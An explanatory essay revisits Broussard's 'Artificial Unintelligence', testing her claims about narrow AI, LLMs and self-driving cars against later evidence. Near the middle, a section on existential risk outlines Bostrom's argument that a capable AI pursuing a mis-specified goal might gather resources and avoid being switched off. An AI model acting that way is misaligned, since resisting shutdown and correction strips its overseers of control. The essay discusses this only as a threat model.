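# Meredith Broussard's "Artificial Unintelligence" and its critique of technochauvinism after large language models

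## What did "Artificial Unintelligence" claim in 2018?

*Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World* is a book by Meredith Broussard, a data journalist who teaches at New York University. MIT Press published it in 2018. It explains to general readers how computers and artificial intelligence (AI) work and argues that people expect too much of both. Broussard followed it in 2023 with *More Than a Glitch*, on discrimination in computer systems. In 2025 the University of Westminster awarded her a doctorate for a thesis that reviews both books.

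In her thesis, *Investigating AI* (2025), Broussard recounts that she studied computer science and English literature, worked on AI in the telecom industry in the 1990s, and then quit for journalism. Around 2011 she turned to data journalism, the practice of finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories, and she later wrote her own AI software for her reporting. The thesis also reprints a long passage from the introduction to *Artificial Unintelligence*, which sets out the book's main claims in their 2018 wording.

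### The right tool for the task

The book's central term is technochauvinism, which Broussard coined and defines as "the assumption that technological solutions are superior to other solutions". She argues instead for using the correct tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes something simpler. Insurance Journal's *Taming Technochauvinism and Accepting Computers Don’t Always Get Things Right* (2018) defines the term more broadly, as the belief that technology is always the solution. Hardly anyone would endorse that belief, and Broussard mostly uses the word to describe conduct. She writes that smart and well-meaning people act like technochauvinists when they are blind to the faults of computational decisions or want to use computers for everything.

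Broussard gave a board book as her example of the simpler tool in a 2018 Los Angeles Times interview, *Talking with Meredith Broussard about 'Artificial Unintelligence'*. She pointed out that children cannot manage a mouse until elementary school, whereas a board book suits them, never runs out of power and can be drooled on. Touchscreens had already weakened the point about the mouse by then, so judgements about the right tool may need revising as tools change. Broussard also confirmed that the "chauvinism" in "technochauvinism" refers to gender. She said that, as a woman of color in the industry, she tended to see different things from her white male colleagues.

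Broussard called One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap laptops to schoolchildren in poor countries, "definitely technochauvinism". Rural pupils often had no electricity at home, and the organisers' solution was a laptop charged by hand crank. Teachers were unsure how to fit the machines into lessons, lesson plans were missing or not in local languages, and schools lacked technical support. People used the laptops, she said, to watch movies, television and porn. Broussard cited no evaluation data for this account in the interview. When the interviewer suggested that the Common Core, a set of American school standards, was another case of technochauvinism, she doubted it, and she called herself "pro-technology" in schools as long as laptops supplement other materials rather than replace them.

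### Arguing by building things

Much of the book consists of what Broussard calls adventures in computer programming. She builds or tries out a piece of technology, appears as a character in the story, and uses what goes wrong to make a point. She rides in a self-driving car and joins a contest to build software aboard a bus crossing the United States. She also builds Bailiwick, a system to help reporters find stories in campaign finance data, which held 94.2 million records at the start of 2017. She shut it down in mid-2017, when the Federal Election Commission changed the format of its data feed. These detailed accounts of how a project can fail don't establish how often projects fail.

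The Titanic chapter introduces machine learning, which means fitting a mathematical model to data so that the model improves at a measured task. Broussard's model uses facts about each passenger, including sex, age and fare class, to predict who survived the sinking in 1912. A programmer can check each prediction against the record. Insurance Journal reports that the model was right 97 percent of the time and that the fare a passenger paid was the most important factor.

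Insurance Journal does not specify whether that percentage comes from passengers Broussard had fitted the model to or from others she had kept back. A flexible model can do very well on the passengers it was fitted to by memorising quirks of the data, and much worse on others. Her argument holds either way, because it concerns what the data leave out. Sourcegraph's *Strange Loop 2019*, a set of notes on a talk Broussard gave about the book's themes, mentions a decision to lock gates that had a horrific outcome for some groups of passengers and not for others. It also describes Jack and Milton, two friends in first class who loaded people into the lifeboats, stayed behind, and then had to jump. Their fates depended on how far they jumped. A model that uses only sex, age and fare would give two such men much the same odds of survival.

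Broussard concludes that no statistical prediction can ever be 100 percent accurate. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a model can get every case in a small set right. A more defensible claim is that outcomes often depend on causes nobody recorded. She also argues that an insurer could use the model to justify cheaper travel insurance for first-class passengers, which she calls absurd because it would penalise people for not being rich. Better accuracy would not answer that objection, because insurance priced with a perfect model would still cost poorer passengers more.

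### The missing textbooks

The other long example began with homework that Broussard (2014) describes in The Atlantic. Oil, gas and coal were wrong answers on her son's worksheet about natural resources because they were not on the teacher's list. She looked for a way to beat Pennsylvania's standardized test for third-graders and concluded that it was to read the right textbook. The companies that write such tests also publish schoolbooks. On one question, children had to write an even three-digit number and explain how they had arrived at it. A correct number with the wrong sort of explanation earned one point out of two, and a McGraw-Hill textbook series drilled pupils in the expected explanation.

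Broussard investigated whether Philadelphia's schools owned the books for their curricula. The school district could not tell her which curriculum each school used, so she inferred it from the district's inventory database. Her program then compared the number of books at each school with the number of students. The work involved at least 15 datasets, according to *Putting the Data Science Into Journalism* in Communications of the ACM.

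Broussard adapted the design from the expert system, a type of AI popular in the 1980s that applies hand-written rules to data. In a second article that year, for the American Journalism Review, Broussard (2014) explained that the software compares what should happen, according to rules drawn from law and policy, with what the data show is happening, and displays the difference. The software does not write the story; a reporter notices something odd in the display and goes to find out why.

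In 2012–2013 the average school in the district had 27 percent of the books its curriculum required, and at least ten schools had none, according to their own records. Filling the shortfall would have cost $68 million. At Tilden Middle School, 117 eighth-graders shared 42 copies of their reading textbook. A copy cost $114.75, while the school received $30.30 per student for books in all subjects. Tilden's average reading score was 29.4 percent, compared with 57.9 percent across the district.

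Broussard then visited a school whose records showed no copies of a calculus book and found 24 new ones in a box on the floor of a locked office. She took this as proof that the district's data problem was "actually a people problem", because budget cuts had removed the staff who would have counted the books. The discovery also weakens her headline figure, which rests on the same records, though here they undercounted the books. Broussard admitted that her calculation could be an overestimate but thought a significant underestimate more likely. The software also didn't test whether extra books raise scores. Tilden had few books and low marks, but poor schools differ from richer ones in many other ways.

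Matthew Ladner, a guest writer on an education blog, objected to her explanation the next day. In *The Atlantic Article that Should Have Been Called “Why Poor Students Should…”*, Ladner (2014) wrote that the district spent about $20,000 per student a year, so it had the money for textbooks and chose to spend it on something else. His objection concerns the cause of the shortage, not its existence, and does little to weaken the lesson Broussard drew in the book, where she wondered why schools spend so much on classroom technology when a cheap solution already works.

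### Dreams and what exists

The introduction distinguishes general AI from narrow AI. General AI is "the Hollywood version", the kind that would power a robot butler or might become sentient and take over the government. Narrow AI is purely mathematical and does specific tasks, and it "is what we actually have". One of the book's examples is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. According to Guthro's (2019) review, also titled *Artificial Unintelligence*, Broussard stresses the millions of hours of human labor behind AlphaGo's training data and holds that the program predicts good moves without thinking. She blames some of the public's confusion on vocabulary, and admits that the phrase "machine learning" suggests a sentient being inside the computer even to her.

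Broussard uses two terms in ways that differ from common usage, which affects any later test of her claims. Researchers usually use "general AI" to mean a system that can handle the wide range of intellectual tasks people can, whether or not it is sentient. Broussard ties that breadth to sentience, which makes the goal sound more fantastic. She also mistakenly writes that general AI "is now called Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI. That name usually refers to a method, building AI from hand-written symbols and rules. Her own textbook software used this method and was very narrow.

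### Popular is not good

Chapter 9 argues that machine learning encourages people to confuse what is popular with what is good. The reasoning is roughly that a computer can count likes, clicks or sales but cannot directly measure quality, so designers use the counts as a substitute. Once a ranking rewards popularity, people start to fake it. Broussard told the Los Angeles Times that people could be expected to cheat on any system built like Facebook, and that its makers should have foreseen this.

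Insurance Journal quotes Broussard as saying that software that learns from existing prices will charge women, poor people and minorities more, because the world already does. Common practice then becomes the standard for what is right. Broussard also applies the distinction between popular and good to her own work. The pizza-ordering calculator her team made on the bus was popular but not good, while Bailiwick was the reverse.

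The argument is strongest against systems that rank by popularity alone. Designers can choose another target, such as expert ratings or measured results, so the problem is more a careless choice of measure than ranking itself. Someone also has to decide what "good" means before building a better ranking, and the book argues that people should make that decision.

### Which claims can evidence test?

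Some of Broussard's claims are statements of fact or forecasts, some are about what computers are, and some are value judgements about when to use them.

| Claim | Kind | Date attached | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s | Fact | The 1990s | Researchers who kept working on it |
| "The cyborg future is not coming anytime soon" | Forecast | None | Machines replacing people widely, within whatever period "soon" means |
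| A self-driving school bus is guaranteed to crash | Forecast | None | A long safe record, if the claim is about crash rates |
| Computers have no sentience | What computers are | None | No agreed test exists |
| Computers have no common sense | What computers are | None | Reliable everyday judgement, if behaviour is the test |
| Laptops should add to books and not replace them | Value judgement | None | Arguments about what schools are for, helped by evidence on learning |

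Only the first row has a date, which makes the other predictions harder to score. Any fleet that drives long enough will have a crash, even with human drivers, so the school bus claim is almost certain to come true if read literally, and that would reveal little about automation. It becomes testable if read as a claim that computers will drive worse than people, but the reader has to supply that comparison. A scorer who takes "anytime soon" to mean five years will judge Broussard more favorably than one who takes it to mean twenty. "Never" is harder still. Her claim that "there are some things machines will never learn" could be proved false, but no amount of time could confirm it.

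Broussard's confidence also varied. In the 2014 article on her software, she wrote that intelligent machines do not exist, then added "(Yet.)". In the book's introduction, she allows that general AI might "theoretically" become sentient, while Guthro concluded from the whole book that Hollywood's AI is "computationally impossible". A fair test of her claims has to specify which of these positions it assesses.

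### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers mostly disputed the book's tone and value judgements. Altschuler (2018) reviewed it in *Meredith Broussard's 'Artificial Unintelligence'* for The Philadelphia Inquirer, where Broussard had once worked. He thought its most valuable lesson was that all data are "socially constructed", meaning that people decide what to count and how. He backed her calls to audit algorithms and, where appropriate, regulate the industry. But he found that her hostility often took her "over the top". The book ends by blaming digital technology for a long list of harms, from economic inequality to the election of Donald Trump, and Altschuler wanted some account of the benefits.

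In *Book Review*, written for a London School of Economics site, Aggarwal (2019) praised the book's plain explanations of machine learning and its case against technochauvinism, and called its assessment of self-driving cars "especially sobering". She found the tone sometimes moralistic and singled out the claim that Silicon Valley's drug culture had fuelled the national opioid crisis. In *Meredith Broussard, Artificial Unintelligence*, Heath (2021) wished Broussard had been harsher on standardized testing. Heath thought the book best suited readers with some background in coding, but Guthro recommended it to the general public.

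The book won a PROSE award from American publishers and the Hacker Prize of the Society for the History of Technology. By the time of her thesis, Broussard counted 375 publications on Google Scholar that used the word "technochauvinism".

None of these four reviewers disputed her account of what computers cannot do. Altschuler compared it with philosopher John Searle's argument that the symbols inside a computer have meaning only for the people who use it. Aggarwal opened with a Google translation from Italian that contained the phrase "dead bathroom", and took the error as a sign that the software could not understand meaning. She wrote that machines "will never actually be intelligent", in the sense of having consciousness, common sense or imagination.

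## Is all AI still narrow after large language models?

Broussard supported her claim that only narrow AI exists by saying that computer scientists gave up on general AI in the 1990s and that it is now called GOFAI. Evidence from before 2018 is enough to check both of these statements. Her claim that only narrow AI exists is harder to judge, because AI now includes large language models (LLMs).

### Did computer scientists give up?

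The philosopher John Haugeland coined "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence" in a 1985 book. He told Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, that it meant the first serious attempt to build machines with the general, flexible intelligence of ordinary people. That aim may be why Broussard merged the two terms, but the name refers to the symbols-and-rules method. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, warns against treating that method as the whole field, which also includes neural networks. The dates don't fit either, since Haugeland called the method old-fashioned because it was already losing ground to neural networks in the mid-1980s.

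The goal of general AI did fade for a while. According to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a computing history column in Communications of the ACM, the dream of human-like machines vanished from textbooks after early predictions proved embarrassingly optimistic. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave the field more modest aims, such as making computers more useful. So Broussard was right about the retreat, though it began well before the 1990s.

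By 2018, companies were again pursuing general AI. Google DeepMind says it started in 2010 with an approach to "building general AI systems". It also built AlphaGo, one of Broussard's examples of narrow AI. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) called the AI of the day "impressive but narrow", much as Broussard would. But it added that AI might eventually match people on virtually every intellectual task, and that a leading research institution should be ready for that.

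Researchers outside those two companies also took the idea seriously. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a 2012 and 2013 poll of four groups of experts on when "high-level machine intelligence" might arrive. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put a similar question to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. They asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition meant to capture "general AI". The combined forecast gave such machines a 10 percent chance of arriving within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45.

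Those dates are shaky, because when the team asked other respondents about automating every occupation, which is logically much the same thing, the 50 percent date was 122 years away. Researchers can also expect such a machine without trying to build it. But people who had given up on general AI are unlikely to have given it even odds within their students' lifetimes. Broussard could have written that most of the field had stopped naming human-like intelligence as its aim by the 1990s, but her sentence was wrong as a description of computer science in 2018.

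### From predicting words to doing tasks

An LLM begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, set at random. Its developers split a vast collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability $p$, the error is $-\log p$, which is large when $p$ is close to 0 and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error. Anything that improves prediction can end up in the weights, including grammar, facts, programming languages and the way French sentences correspond to English ones.

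At this stage the network can continue text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it on examples of requests paired with good responses. They also have people compare its answers, then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In mathematics and programming, a program can replace the human judge. It tests many attempts by the model, and further training makes the successful kind more likely.

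Developers can then connect the model to tools. The model writes a command, for example to search the web or run a program, and other software carries it out. The result goes into the context window, the text the model takes in before it predicts the next token. Repeating this loop produces an agent, which can write a program, run it, find that it fails and try to fix it.

A language model trained with reinforcement learning still predicts tokens, but the most likely token is no longer simply the most popular one, because training can make a rare continuation probable if it leads to a correct answer. This weakens any argument that applies Broussard's point that popular is not the same as good to language models just because they predict the next token. Human feedback can still make models favor what is popular, since raters may reward whatever pleases them.

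Broussard described narrow AI as purely mathematical and built for a specific task, but LLMs show that a system can have the first trait without the second. An LLM is as mathematical as her Titanic model, but its users choose the task, often after training and sometimes with a request that nobody prepared the model for. The two traits went together in 2018 because developers usually built a separate model for each job.

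Haugeland's interview contains an example of the difference. In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a translation program could handle the sentence "The box was in the pen". A person knows that a box won't fit inside a fountain pen, so the pen must be a playpen. A symbolic program could store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it had no efficient way to work out that size was the relevant fact. If another sentence mentioned missing microfilm, the box might be tiny enough to fit in a fountain pen. Haugeland called GOFAI's results on this problem "never better than dismal". Current LLMs routinely handle such sentences, even though nobody wrote a rule about pens. If common sense means getting everyday cases like this right, Broussard's claim that computers have none no longer holds.

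### Solving open problems

The most striking evidence from 2026 comes from mathematics. In October, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that any method needs exponential time in the worst cases. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than $n$, which contradicts the hypothesis. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

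An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude discovered the result, and a version of it exists in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The paper's listing is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

More followed in November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The statement is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. It implies that no method can compute a quantity called the permanent for large grids of numbers using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

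An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared the same month. The conjecture dates from 1859 and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In August, Scientific American had described the problem as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that month that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a longstanding bound on a related question.

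These results show extraordinary ability, but not necessarily generality, since a chess program can beat every human and do nothing else. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Anthropic's abstract does not describe how the company trained the internal model.

A smaller result from the spring is better evidence of breadth because it came from Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model that customers were also using to write software and draft emails. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who learned that the model had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about "generative AI". By late 2026, agents built on the leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

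### Why critics still reject the word "general"

In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the vocabulary of AI is misleading. She lists technologies that share the label "AI", including protein-structure prediction, face matching, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots. Their shared name, she writes, creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when they are separate systems and "all purpose-built". This is a fair warning about the label, and nobody should credit a chatbot with what a protein model can do. But the argument works less well for LLMs, because the same chatbot can write programs and also translate, which Bender lists as a separate technology.

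Bender also distinguishes several meanings of "generalization". It can mean that a system works on data it wasn't trained on, or that one type of algorithm suits many jobs once developers train a separate system for each. The most ambitious meaning is a machine that learns as flexibly as people do. LLMs fall between the last two. One trained model does many jobs, but its weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't keep learning from experience as a person would.

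Bender's deeper objection is that LLMs only manipulate the form of language. People make sense of words by imagining a mind behind them, even when a machine produced the words. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s, when users confided in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their statements into questions. Bender suspects that people who test LLMs make a similar mistake when they see reasoning in the output.

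The Communications of the ACM column has evidence for this suspicion. Its author tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant does better by switching doors. ChatGPT explained the standard version perfectly. The author then wrote six variants, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped, and ChatGPT's answer was still to switch. In one variant, the host had opened a door and revealed the car. A correct answer to a famous puzzle may therefore reflect how often the puzzle appears in the training text.

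That explanation doesn't extend to Knuth's problem, which had no published solution to repeat. A reader's tendency to imagine a mind behind the text also can't explain why a proof passes in Lean, because software checks the proof. The form-only account may still be correct about understanding, if understanding requires more than performance, but it has held up badly as a prediction of what LLMs can do.

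In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) object that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed meaning, and the range of definitions supports their objection.

| Meaning of "general" | Where it comes from | What would settle it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient, like a film robot | Broussard's "Hollywood version" | No agreed test | Unresolved |
| Handles a wide range of intellectual tasks | Common usage among researchers | Performance | Largely met in text, code and mathematics, though unevenly |
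| Does most human professions as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom | Performance | Not met |
| Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues | Performance and cost | Not met |
| Earns $100 billion in profit | A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, cited by Hanna and Bender | Accounts | Not met |

Broussard's claim that all AI is narrow still holds under the stricter definitions of general AI and under the one that requires sentience. But it doesn't accurately describe how the systems work, because an LLM isn't "built for a specific task." "Broad but uneven" would be closer than either of her terms, "narrow" or "general."

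### The pocket money test

While writing her thesis, Broussard tested NotebookLM, a generative AI tool from Google for working with documents. On October 8, 2024, she uploaded a PDF of *Artificial Unintelligence* and asked the tool to summarise the introduction and each of the 12 chapters, using the prompt "summarize chapter X".

Broussard judged NotebookLM's first summaries close to adequate but found a mistake in the summary of chapter 1. The book describes a kindergarten class that counts the pockets in the room each week. The children are still learning to count, so their totals are always slightly off, and Broussard uses them to show that every dataset contains human error. In NotebookLM's version, the children collected pocket money. Broussard explained that her phrase "kindergarten pocket data collectors" is unique, whereas "pocket money" is common, and that the model had picked the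 popular words over the good ones. On Google Trends, she found far more interest in "pocket money" than in "pocket data".

Broussard's explanation is plausible. Training on ordinary text should make "money" a strong candidate after "pocket", and a model could write the familiar phrase in place of an unusual one in the source. But Google Trends measures what people search for, not what a model's training text contains. The model's prediction also depends on everything in its context window, including the book. Broussard had only one error from one product. A proper test would repeat the request many times, compare several models, and replace "pocket" with a word that doesn't begin a common phrase to see whether the mistake disappears.

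Broussard described the upload inconsistently. She expected good summaries because the book had been in a common AI training dataset, without her consent, and because uploading it would "re-train a smaller model". A few pages later she correctly described the upload as filling the context window of Gemini 1.5, the Google model behind NotebookLM. An upload adds text to the model's input without changing its weights, as retraining would. The pocket money mistake therefore looks worse, because the correct wording was available in the input when the model made the error.

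Most of the summaries included footnotes, but the ones Broussard clicked on led to unrelated passages. She called them hallucinations, though a fault in the software that attaches the links could produce the same result, and she didn't investigate which it was. Either way, the footnotes were useless for checking a claim. When she asked for a critique of the whole book, the answer referred to "source excerpts", though she had uploaded everything. She suspected a hallucination or a way to dodge copyright claims, but NotebookLM may have passed only selected passages to the model.

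One of Broussard's complaints about the summary of her introduction is weaker than it looks. The summary ended with the hope for a future in which technology "enhances, rather than threatens, our lives", and she doubted that she had ever used such dramatic phrasing. But in the passage she quotes from the introduction, she compares the edge of what technology can do to a cliff and adds, "beyond it lies danger".

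She concluded from this that such models "produce mediocrity, not excellence". The summaries' bold type, bullet points and habitual closing "Overall" bored her. She estimated that each was 500–800 words long, whereas her own introduction covers chapters 5 to 10 in a total of 1,153 words. But she hadn't told NotebookLM what length or style she wanted, or who the summaries were for. She was also comparing its output with her own published prose, which she admitted she naturally preferred. A fair comparison would give both versions to readers who didn't know which was which.

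Her verdict on these summaries is still persuasive, because anyone can read them in the thesis and see the repetition. But it doesn't follow that a system built on prediction must be mediocre. The mathematical results of 2026 also came from models that predict tokens, and nobody would call those results mediocre. Broussard's narrower conclusion, that generative AI had a long way to go before it could write anything but mediocre prose, is a judgement about style in 2024, so mathematical proofs can't refute it.

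### "Merely another technology"

The word "threatens" also prompted Broussard to write that she usually goes out of her way to explain that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". In support, she cited her book's account of how software recommends songs, a process she called "procedural and unthreatening" and no reason to expect machines to rise up. In the book's introduction, she argues that a computer has no motive to attack anyone because it has no sentience or soul; it executes a command and then waits for the next one.

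Bender takes a similar position. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she worries about privacy, the environmental impact of data centers and the effect of chatbots on mental health, not about algorithms becoming conscious and deciding to kill people. In 2023 hundreds of machine learning experts, many of them senior managers, signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Communications of the ACM column questions their motives and treats the statement as "critihype", criticism that makes a product seem more important than it is. According to the column, a warning that "large language models will kill us all" would only prompt people to ask how, exactly.

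Researchers who fear extinction have an answer that doesn't require a conscious machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). People might give a very capable system a goal that differs slightly from what they really want. Some steps help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. A good planner will tend to take those steps whether or not it feels anything, just as a chess program takes a queen without any desire to win. If the system plans better than the people in charge, they may not be able to correct the mistake.

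The argument assumes that machines will become far better planners than people and will pursue goals consistently, and both assumptions are open to dispute. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 thought a sudden leap unlikely, giving a median estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI would vastly outperform people at everything within two years of matching them. Even so, their median estimate was a 5 percent chance of a long-run outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks.

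Salesmanship is a poor explanation for those answers, because the survey was confidential, 82 percent of the respondents worked in academia, and chatbots like ChatGPT were still years away. Their estimates are opinions and could be badly wrong. But anyone who states flatly that AI is no existential threat has to address capable systems that pursue the wrong goal, and Broussard's arguments are about sentience and song recommendations.

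## Was she right about self-driving cars?

Broussard's claims about self-driving cars are easier to check than most of her claims, because she described how the cars worked and they have since driven hundreds of millions of miles. In her chapter on them, she recalls a 2007 ride that nearly ended in a crash. Google began the project that became Waymo, now the leading American robotaxi company, two years later, so that ride is weak evidence about the cars of 2018, when the book came out. But she was still unimpressed in 2018. In *The trolley problem* (2019), an excerpt from the chapter, she writes that the self-driving car "doesn't really work" except in easy conditions, such as a clear day on an empty highway with fresh lines. She also wrote that a self-driving school bus was guaranteed to crash.

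On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Broussard responded in The Atlantic with *Self-Driving Cars Still Don't Know How to See*. She called the death inevitable, listed technical faults in the cars, and argued that technochauvinism made investors and engineers willing to ignore them.

### The crash in Tempe

In the article, Broussard raised the possibility that Uber had programmed the car to save its occupants and kill the bystander, but added that it was too soon to tell. In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published findings that describe a very different failure.

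The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and kept switching between labels without ever identifying her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but then held off braking for one second. Uber had added that delay to keep false alarms from causing violent maneuvers. The car was also not designed to brake hard merely to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. That was left to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture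 as a contributing factor.

Broussard's suspicion came from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of many. In the book, she imagines an autonomous Mercedes skidding toward children at a bus stop beside a tree. Citing press reports that Mercedes would always protect the people inside, she says the software would steer the car into the children. That scenario requires a car that can identify what is in front of it and predict how each maneuver will end, but Uber's software kept switching between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle and as a bicycle.

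Uber's engineers did make a choice about risk, though. The one-second delay avoided needless hard braking but left people on the road dependent on a bored operator. Broussard asked whether readers trusted "the unknown programmers" who make such decisions, and her question applies better to that delay than to the trolley problem.

Both the chapter and the article also state that every self-driving experiment had required a driver and an engineer on board at all times. This was false by March 2018. Waymo (2017) dates its first public-road trip with nobody in the driver's seat to 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode from a park to a doctor's office. *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017) reported that the company began testing minivans in Arizona in October 2017 with only an employee in the back seat, who could press a button to stop the van but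 couldn't steer it. *Waymo Early Riders Can Hail Actual Driverless Minivans Now* (Korosec, 2018), published five days before Herzberg's death, reported that Waymo had since sent out dozens of empty minivans and was opening driverless rides to a small group of volunteers.

The statement was wrong about Uber too. Broussard wrote that a pedestrian had died "even with that safety measure", but Uber had dropped the second operator less than five months before the crash, leaving only one in the car, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that the cut had increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard, so an accurate account would have made Broussard's case against Uber stronger.

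### The technical objections

Broussard wrote that autonomous cars can't operate where lane markings have worn away, as on many New York streets. That is a reasonable worry about a car that steers by using cameras to follow lane markings, but it didn't apply even to the Uber car. Uber's staff first drove each route to map its curbs, signs, markings and buildings. The car then found its position by comparing that map with readings from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's robotaxis also rely on pre-mapped roads (Quartz, 2026). Changes to the roads can still cause problems. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* cites a passenger in Miami whose Waymo reached the edge of its permitted area because of construction, braked abruptly and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes.

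Her claims about the weather were better supported. Uber didn't allow testing in heavy rain or snow, and an analyst told Krisher that Waymo had picked Phoenix for its dry climate and knew its system wasn't ready for bad weather. Her explanation that lidar beams bounce off rain and snow was also sound. Robotaxis now combine lidar with cameras and with radar, which works better in rain, and Waymo's cars do drive in the rain. But Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo's published safety data include little driving in snow because they come from cities that get very little of it. In July 2026 the company was preparing to start driverless operations in Denver.

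Laboratory tests had shown that small changes to an image could fool the neural networks that recognise objects, and Broussard warned that a sparkly unicorn sticker might hide a stop sign from a car. The danger was real for a car that relied on its camera alone. She mentioned that engineers could program stops into the car's map, which gives it a second source. But a map can't record a sign that moves, such as the stop arm on a school bus. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and federal agencies opened investigations. The fault may not have been in image recognition, because a car that recognises the bus must also apply the right rule, but it was still an awkward failure for software that was supposed to have mastered ordinary traffic law.

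Her objection about GPS was mistaken from the start. She asked what would happen if a jammer in the next lane cut off the navigation of a self-driving school bus at 75 mph. The Uber car used GPS to establish its position when the operator switched the system on. After that it relied mainly on lidar and the map, with motion sensors to refine the estimate, so it could have kept track of its position without GPS. A failure that hits a whole fleet at once is a more realistic worry. In April 2026, according to Understanding AI, robotaxis from the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

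Broussard's last technical example was a fire truck that pulls out from the side of the road. She wrote that autonomous cars save computing power by predicting the paths of moving objects only, and so can't react in time when a parked vehicle starts moving. This overstates the problem, because the software updates its estimates continually and can brake once the truck moves. But the weakness she found was real, and it contributed to Herzberg's death. The Uber software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Newer systems can allow for the chance that a parked vehicle will pull out. They can also be too cautious. In one case, a Waymo stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and a driver rear-ended it.

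Broussard also objected that a car's two onboard computers would give off enough heat to warm a 400-square-foot room, and that nobody had worked out how to cool them. That objection no longer holds, because Waymo has since driven 92 million miles in Phoenix without a human driver.

### Waymo's crash record

The main peer-reviewed study of Waymo's safety is by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections.

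Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. To build the human benchmark, its researchers take police-reported crashes and total mileage from the places where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of those are never reported to the police. This adjustment favors Waymo, but even without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent, compared with 82 percent.

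The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of hundreds of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 of these in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and compared them with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving.

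| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Reportable to police (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

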